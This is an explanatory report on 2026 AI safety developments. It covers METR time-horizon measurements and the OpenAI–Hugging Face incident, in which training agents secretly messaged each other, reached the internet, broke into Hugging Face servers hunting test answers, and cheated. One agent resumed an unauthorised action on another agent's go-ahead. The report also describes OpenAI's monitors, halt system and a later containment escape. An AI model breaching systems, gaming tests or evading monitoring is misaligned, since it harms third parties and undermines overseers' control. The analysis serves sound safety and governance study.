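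The experts became more pessimistic about testing before release, and list its growing difficulty among the year's main developments. Testing became harder partly because of evaluation awareness and partly because models got better at "reward hacking", or finding loopholes that earn a good score without doing the intended task. Ordinary tests can also miss faults unrelated to deception. In one study, training language models to sound warmer made them 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed about the same. Tests for agents have similar limits and lack common standards. Outside researchers mostly cannot examine the systems that companies use internally, which can be more capable than the public ones.

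The 2026 report describes safeguards, including the limits of human approval and of closed environments, much as the January 2025 report did. It again recommends no policies.

### Time horizons by late 2026

The two-hour figure was out of date before the second edition appeared. By mid-January 2026, the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours at 50% success, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that the next version, Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had reached about 12 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. By March she considered her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative.

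She did not take the 12 hours literally. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few very long tasks and had often estimated, rather than measured, how long they take humans. Even the bottom of that interval is more than double the figure for August 2025. METR had enlarged its set of tasks in January, but METR (2026) acknowledged that the new set still contained relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. In March it corrected a mistake in its statistical model, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. On 8 May METR added a measurement of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. The warning was probably connected to that measurement, and by then the tasks were more or less too easy to measure the best public models.

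*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), one of two later reanalyses, was posted on the forum LessWrong under the pseudonym ErnestScribbler. It varied the treatment of the human times, which changed the rate at which horizons double by less than 10%. The trend is therefore more reliable than any single horizon, which a systematic error in the human times could make wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

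Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that increasing a time horizon by the same multiple is not equally hard at every length. For AI systems, tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult than two-minute tasks, but beyond 30 minutes the difficulty climbs steadily. The rise from under 10 minutes to half an hour in the 2026 report falls almost entirely within the range where difficulty hardly changes. The later rise from two hours to 12 is more impressive because it falls where difficulty climbs steadily.

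METR's next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, came out on 20 November and added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at programming. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is unfortunate for human oversight, because people have to review the work that software cannot check automatically, and that work takes the most time to review.

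## The agent incidents of 2026 and the responses to them

The Medicare portal breach was one of several cases in 2026 in which agents under development entered systems without permission. The best documented is the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models and datasets. It led to a brief from a UN scientific panel, a dispute over whether the agents or the company had failed, and changes at OpenAI.

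### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

During May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. In much of this training, the agents had no permission to use the internet or communicate with one another, but they found ways to do both, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The first message between agents dates from 12 May, and the first unintended internet access from 26 May. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. On 5 July, OpenAI opened a security investigation because agent activity had disabled an internal service, but the leaders in charge did not know how significant the messages were. Their staff fixed the weaknesses they had found and restarted the company's cybersecurity tests.

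Those tests measured how well models could exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have, to see what the models could do. By 8 July the agents were online again, and over the next few days they broke into Hugging Face while looking for answers to the tests. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

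Most of the agents had already found the right answer by cheating. Some had read online that the test also checked how an agent reached its answer, so they kept trying to satisfy that check. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and the break-in did not improve their scores.

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also copied some private test data into a public dataset. Inside OpenAI, they gained full administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products.

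Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's security alert. OpenAI connected the two events on 20 July and made its role public the next day. It published a full technical report on 26 August. On the same day, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, released an independent investigation of the models' behaviour.

### How the case bears on the January 2025 warnings

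Bengio and colleagues had warned that users might not always know what their own agents were doing. In this case the user was the company that had built the agents and could inspect their records, yet 54 days passed between the first unintended internet access and the alert that exposed what had happened. Axios reported the missed signs in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

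The case also supports the warning about interactions between AI systems. OpenAI had set agents to work separately, but they shared discoveries and divided up the work. One agent wrote that running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised, and stopped. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent continued. This resembles hijacking, except that the instruction came from another agent instead of an attacker. Other agents read similar messages and refused to take part, so a test of one agent working alone would have been a poor predictor of the group's behaviour.

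Tracing the agents was also difficult, at least for outsiders. Hugging Face suspected an AI agent from the start, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the company did not learn whose it was until the following week.

Several of the other warnings remain untested. Nobody was approving the agents' actions one by one, so the case gives no evidence on whether human approval would have prevented the break-in. It also doesn't test the warnings about outsiders hijacking agents or directing them to attack, because neither happened. Cohen and colleagues' argument remains untested too, because it concerns an agent that behaves well in a test in order to misbehave after release, and these agents misbehaved during the test. The January 2025 report warned that tests might give false reassurance, but the harm in this case came from running the test.

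This was also not loss of control as Bengio and colleagues defined it in January 2025, because OpenAI could still stop the agents once it understood what they were doing. It was closer to active loss of control than to passive loss of control.

### The UN Panel's brief

The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. It has 40 members, and its co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa of the Philippines. On 21 September 2026 the Panel released its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, which draws on disclosures by both companies, METR's investigation and wider research.

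Bengio summed up the brief's argument in the accompanying press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026). Researchers had long warned that loss of control could follow from a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. In the summer of 2026, he said, all three came together in a real system instead of a laboratory. These conditions closely match the factors in the second International AI Safety Report, which had relied mostly on staged experiments for evidence about misaligned goals.

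The Panel defines loss of control more broadly than the January 2025 report did, as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The agents' activity in early July arguably meets this definition, since OpenAI tried to constrain the agents and they were back online within days. It does not meet the January 2025 definition, which requires that there be no clear way to regain control. This difference may explain some of the disagreement over how alarming the incident was.

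The Panel also argues that governance must move from AI models to AI agents. OpenAI's follow-up work supports this. After the incident, the company built a test of how often a model tries to compromise the systems around it, and found that the rate could be more than 100 times lower when the same model ran with ChatGPT's scaffolding and standing instructions. A rule based only on the model would therefore treat a fairly safe agent and a dangerous one alike. Failures can also spread from one company or country to another, and the Panel points out that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern. It therefore suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security.

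The brief reviews practices from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, including incident reporting and independent scrutiny, as options for governments, but makes no recommendations. It gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control, but the Panel does not treat that uncertainty as a reason to think AI will stay controllable. The press release goes further and says that the traditional model of safeguarding "is unravelling". That is a broad conclusion to draw mainly from one company's failure, especially since the company had left many of its usual safeguards off.

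### Misaligned agents or a careless company

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the Panel presents a corporate failure as a technical mystery. In their view, the system did what OpenAI built it to do. They argue that the company gave agents a fixed goal and no legitimate way to reach it, and did not enforce the limits, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. They think the Panel's brief shifts blame from the company to the model, and that corporate liability already gives governments grounds to act without relying on disputed predictions of catastrophe.

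Tucker and colleagues also object to the Panel's language. The brief includes a disclaimer that words such as "goal" and "cheat" do not imply a humanlike mind, but elsewhere describes agents as willingly making a sacrifice for the group. They argue that the text a model writes while working shows only what output was plausible given its training and input, and is not evidence of intention.

The two sides are closer on the facts than the titles suggest. The Panel itself says the immediate lesson of the incident is that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. It also says the agents' behaviour followed from deliberate corporate choices about training, testing and access. An outside expert quoted in Scientific American called letting the agents get that far "probably slightly reckless in some ways".

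The Panel differs from Tucker and colleagues mainly over whether ordinary security and liability would be enough. The Panel's more serious concern is that current training can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. If so, better security would help for a while, but more capable agents would find ways around it. Tucker and colleagues see the problem as a company with weak incentives to be careful, and their remedy is to hold it responsible.

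Each side has some evidence in its favour. The hundredfold difference between two set-ups of the same model suggests that OpenAI's choices mattered a great deal, as the critics say. But the agents already had the right answer and attacked another company to pass a check that did not exist, which is hard to reconcile with "exactly what it was built to do". OpenAI also found that cheating had become more common during training, and that the training had unintentionally rewarded it. Whether to call this misalignment or bad engineering is partly a choice of words, because a company can be careless about something it does not yet know how to prevent.

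The dispute about the agents' written reasoning matters less in practice, because someone monitoring an agent only needs to believe that text about breaking into a server tends to come before a break-in, whether or not the agent has intentions.

The Panel also raises limits to liability that the critics play down. The brief mentions difficulties over causation, what counts as reasonable care, and losses too large for one company to pay. The missed signs in May might help Hugging Face prove carelessness under the general rules that already apply in California. But such a claim comes after the harm, and the victim has to know whose agent it was, which Hugging Face found out because OpenAI told it.

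### Ten principles for managing agents

More practical advice came out of a meeting of scientists, companies and officials in Singapore in May 2026, two months before the incident became public. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, set out the research agenda that followed, as lead writers for more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. A companion report on managing the risks of agents lists ten principles, which in plain terms come to roughly this:

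| Stage | Principle | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Design and development | Least privilege | Give an agent only the access its task needs |
| | Traceable identity | Make it possible to link an action to an agent and the people behind it |
| | Auditability | Keep records that others can check |
| Testing and deployment | Validated deployment | Get evidence that the agent works in its intended setting before relying on it |
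| | Adversarial resilience | Make the agent hard to hijack or attack |
| | Multi-agent stability | Check that agents remain safe when they interact |
| Operation and monitoring | Runtime assurance | Check the agent's behaviour while it works |
| | Interruptibility | Make sure that people can stop it |
| | Legibility | Make its actions understandable to people |
| | Human oversight | Keep people able to judge its actions and step in |

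Least privilege, an old rule in computer security, suits agents because it works whatever the cause of a failure. An agent that can only read one folder cannot delete another, whether it has made a mistake, an attacker has hijacked it or its training has gone wrong. But an agent with less access is less useful, and somebody has to predict what access each task will need.

Interruptibility matters because detecting a problem does no good if nobody can stop the agent. A stop mechanism that depends on the agent's cooperation, or on each programmer remembering to include it, may fail when people most need it.

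The case for multi-agent stability is that agents that are safe individually are not always safe as a group. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, said in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that tests of single agents cannot always predict how interacting agents behave, and that group size alone can change the outcome. Casper and Mindermann report that the evidence and tools behind the ten principles vary considerably in maturity. Multi-agent stability is one of the least developed areas. Multi-agent systems and agent supply chains (the models, tools and services from different suppliers that an agent relies on) are still subjects of research.

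It is also unclear who is responsible for an agent, because developers, the businesses that deploy agents, cloud companies and open-source projects each control only part of the system. A hotel that runs a booking agent, for instance, can restrict the agent's access to guest records but can't retrain the model. Companies also increasingly use AI to oversee other AI, including in safety tests, so people have to find a way to check the AI doing the overseeing.

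Casper and Mindermann say that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger reasons to use them. Their view of incentives is similar to that of Tucker and colleagues.

### What OpenAI changed

After the July break-in, OpenAI halted research runs in which its leading models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then let them resume case by case. On 18 August, it announced further measures in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and was keeping its largest planned training run on hold. It also extended automated monitoring to all tool-using training and tests of its stronger models. The system was meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of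 detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

On 20 September, an agent in training reached the internet again and sent questions to an outside chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its safety case, a structured argument that the training was safe, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. The safety case had also assumed that monitoring would detect any successful attempt, and it did, flagging the behaviour within 15 minutes. A person began to review it three minutes later, but stopping the job took about two and a half hours. *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), on the technology site TechSpot, says in a headline that the "kill switch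 failed", which might explain the delay.

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added two independent layers of network protection. It described the resulting system on 18 November in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), summarises it in detail. OpenAI now relies on different safeguards at different stages:

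- **Research.** The company says that it cannot yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm, so it trains leading models without internet access and monitors all their output. Its strongest models continually try to break through the barriers to find weaknesses. If a model reaches the internet, the system stops the job automatically.
- **Internal use.** Employees use a model for real work before its release. At this stage it can reach the internet, OpenAI's source code and its internal messages, so the company depends more on the model's own behaviour, on automated filters and on monitoring.
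- **Public release.** OpenAI adds further tests, including some by outsiders for its most capable models, and investigates misuse afterwards.

A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. OpenAI also built a central halt system for research jobs, which it describes in *Control Room*. The system stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also stops it if Control Room itself breaks down. The halt happens in the shared infrastructure that runs the models, so it works whether or not a researcher wrote a stop function into a particular program.

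### Evidence that the measures work

The September case is probably the best evidence about monitoring, because it was a real event and came after OpenAI had strengthened its system. Fifteen minutes is a large improvement on 54 days. The case is also evidence against the network barriers, which failed after two months of work on them.

OpenAI also reports that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the company had used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitors better at catching this kind of behaviour, which it could not do for a new kind of failure. An alert also helps only if people act on it, and people had seen warning signs in May without acting on them. Finally, the monitors rely partly on the models' chain of thought, which training can make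 less informative.

The hundredfold drop in attempts to compromise systems is encouraging, but running large numbers of agents can cancel much of the benefit. If an agent attempts a break-in on 1% of runs and better instructions cut this to 0.01%, the expected number of attempts over 10,000 independent runs falls from 100 to one. There is still a 63% chance of at least one attempt, which may be enough if agents can share what they find.

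The 35-second halt solves only the last part of the problem, because under the August rules an hour could pass between the first sign of trouble and a decision to pause. Automatic stops remove this wait when a model with no internet permission goes online, since no legitimate task would require that. But a model that employees use for real work may go online all day, so someone still has to judge which of its actions are wrong. Halting a model's output also does not undo anything it has already done on another company's servers.

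OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models, which gives competitors a reason to do less of it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes full safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

Nearly all the evidence that the new measures work comes from the company that designed them. METR and Redwood Research examined the July incident, but their report came out before the September failure and the November account. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed OpenAI's separate decision that autumn to hold back a model that had fallen short in safety tests. But he told the Science Media Centre that such choices should not depend solely on a company's voluntary process, and called for independent oversight.
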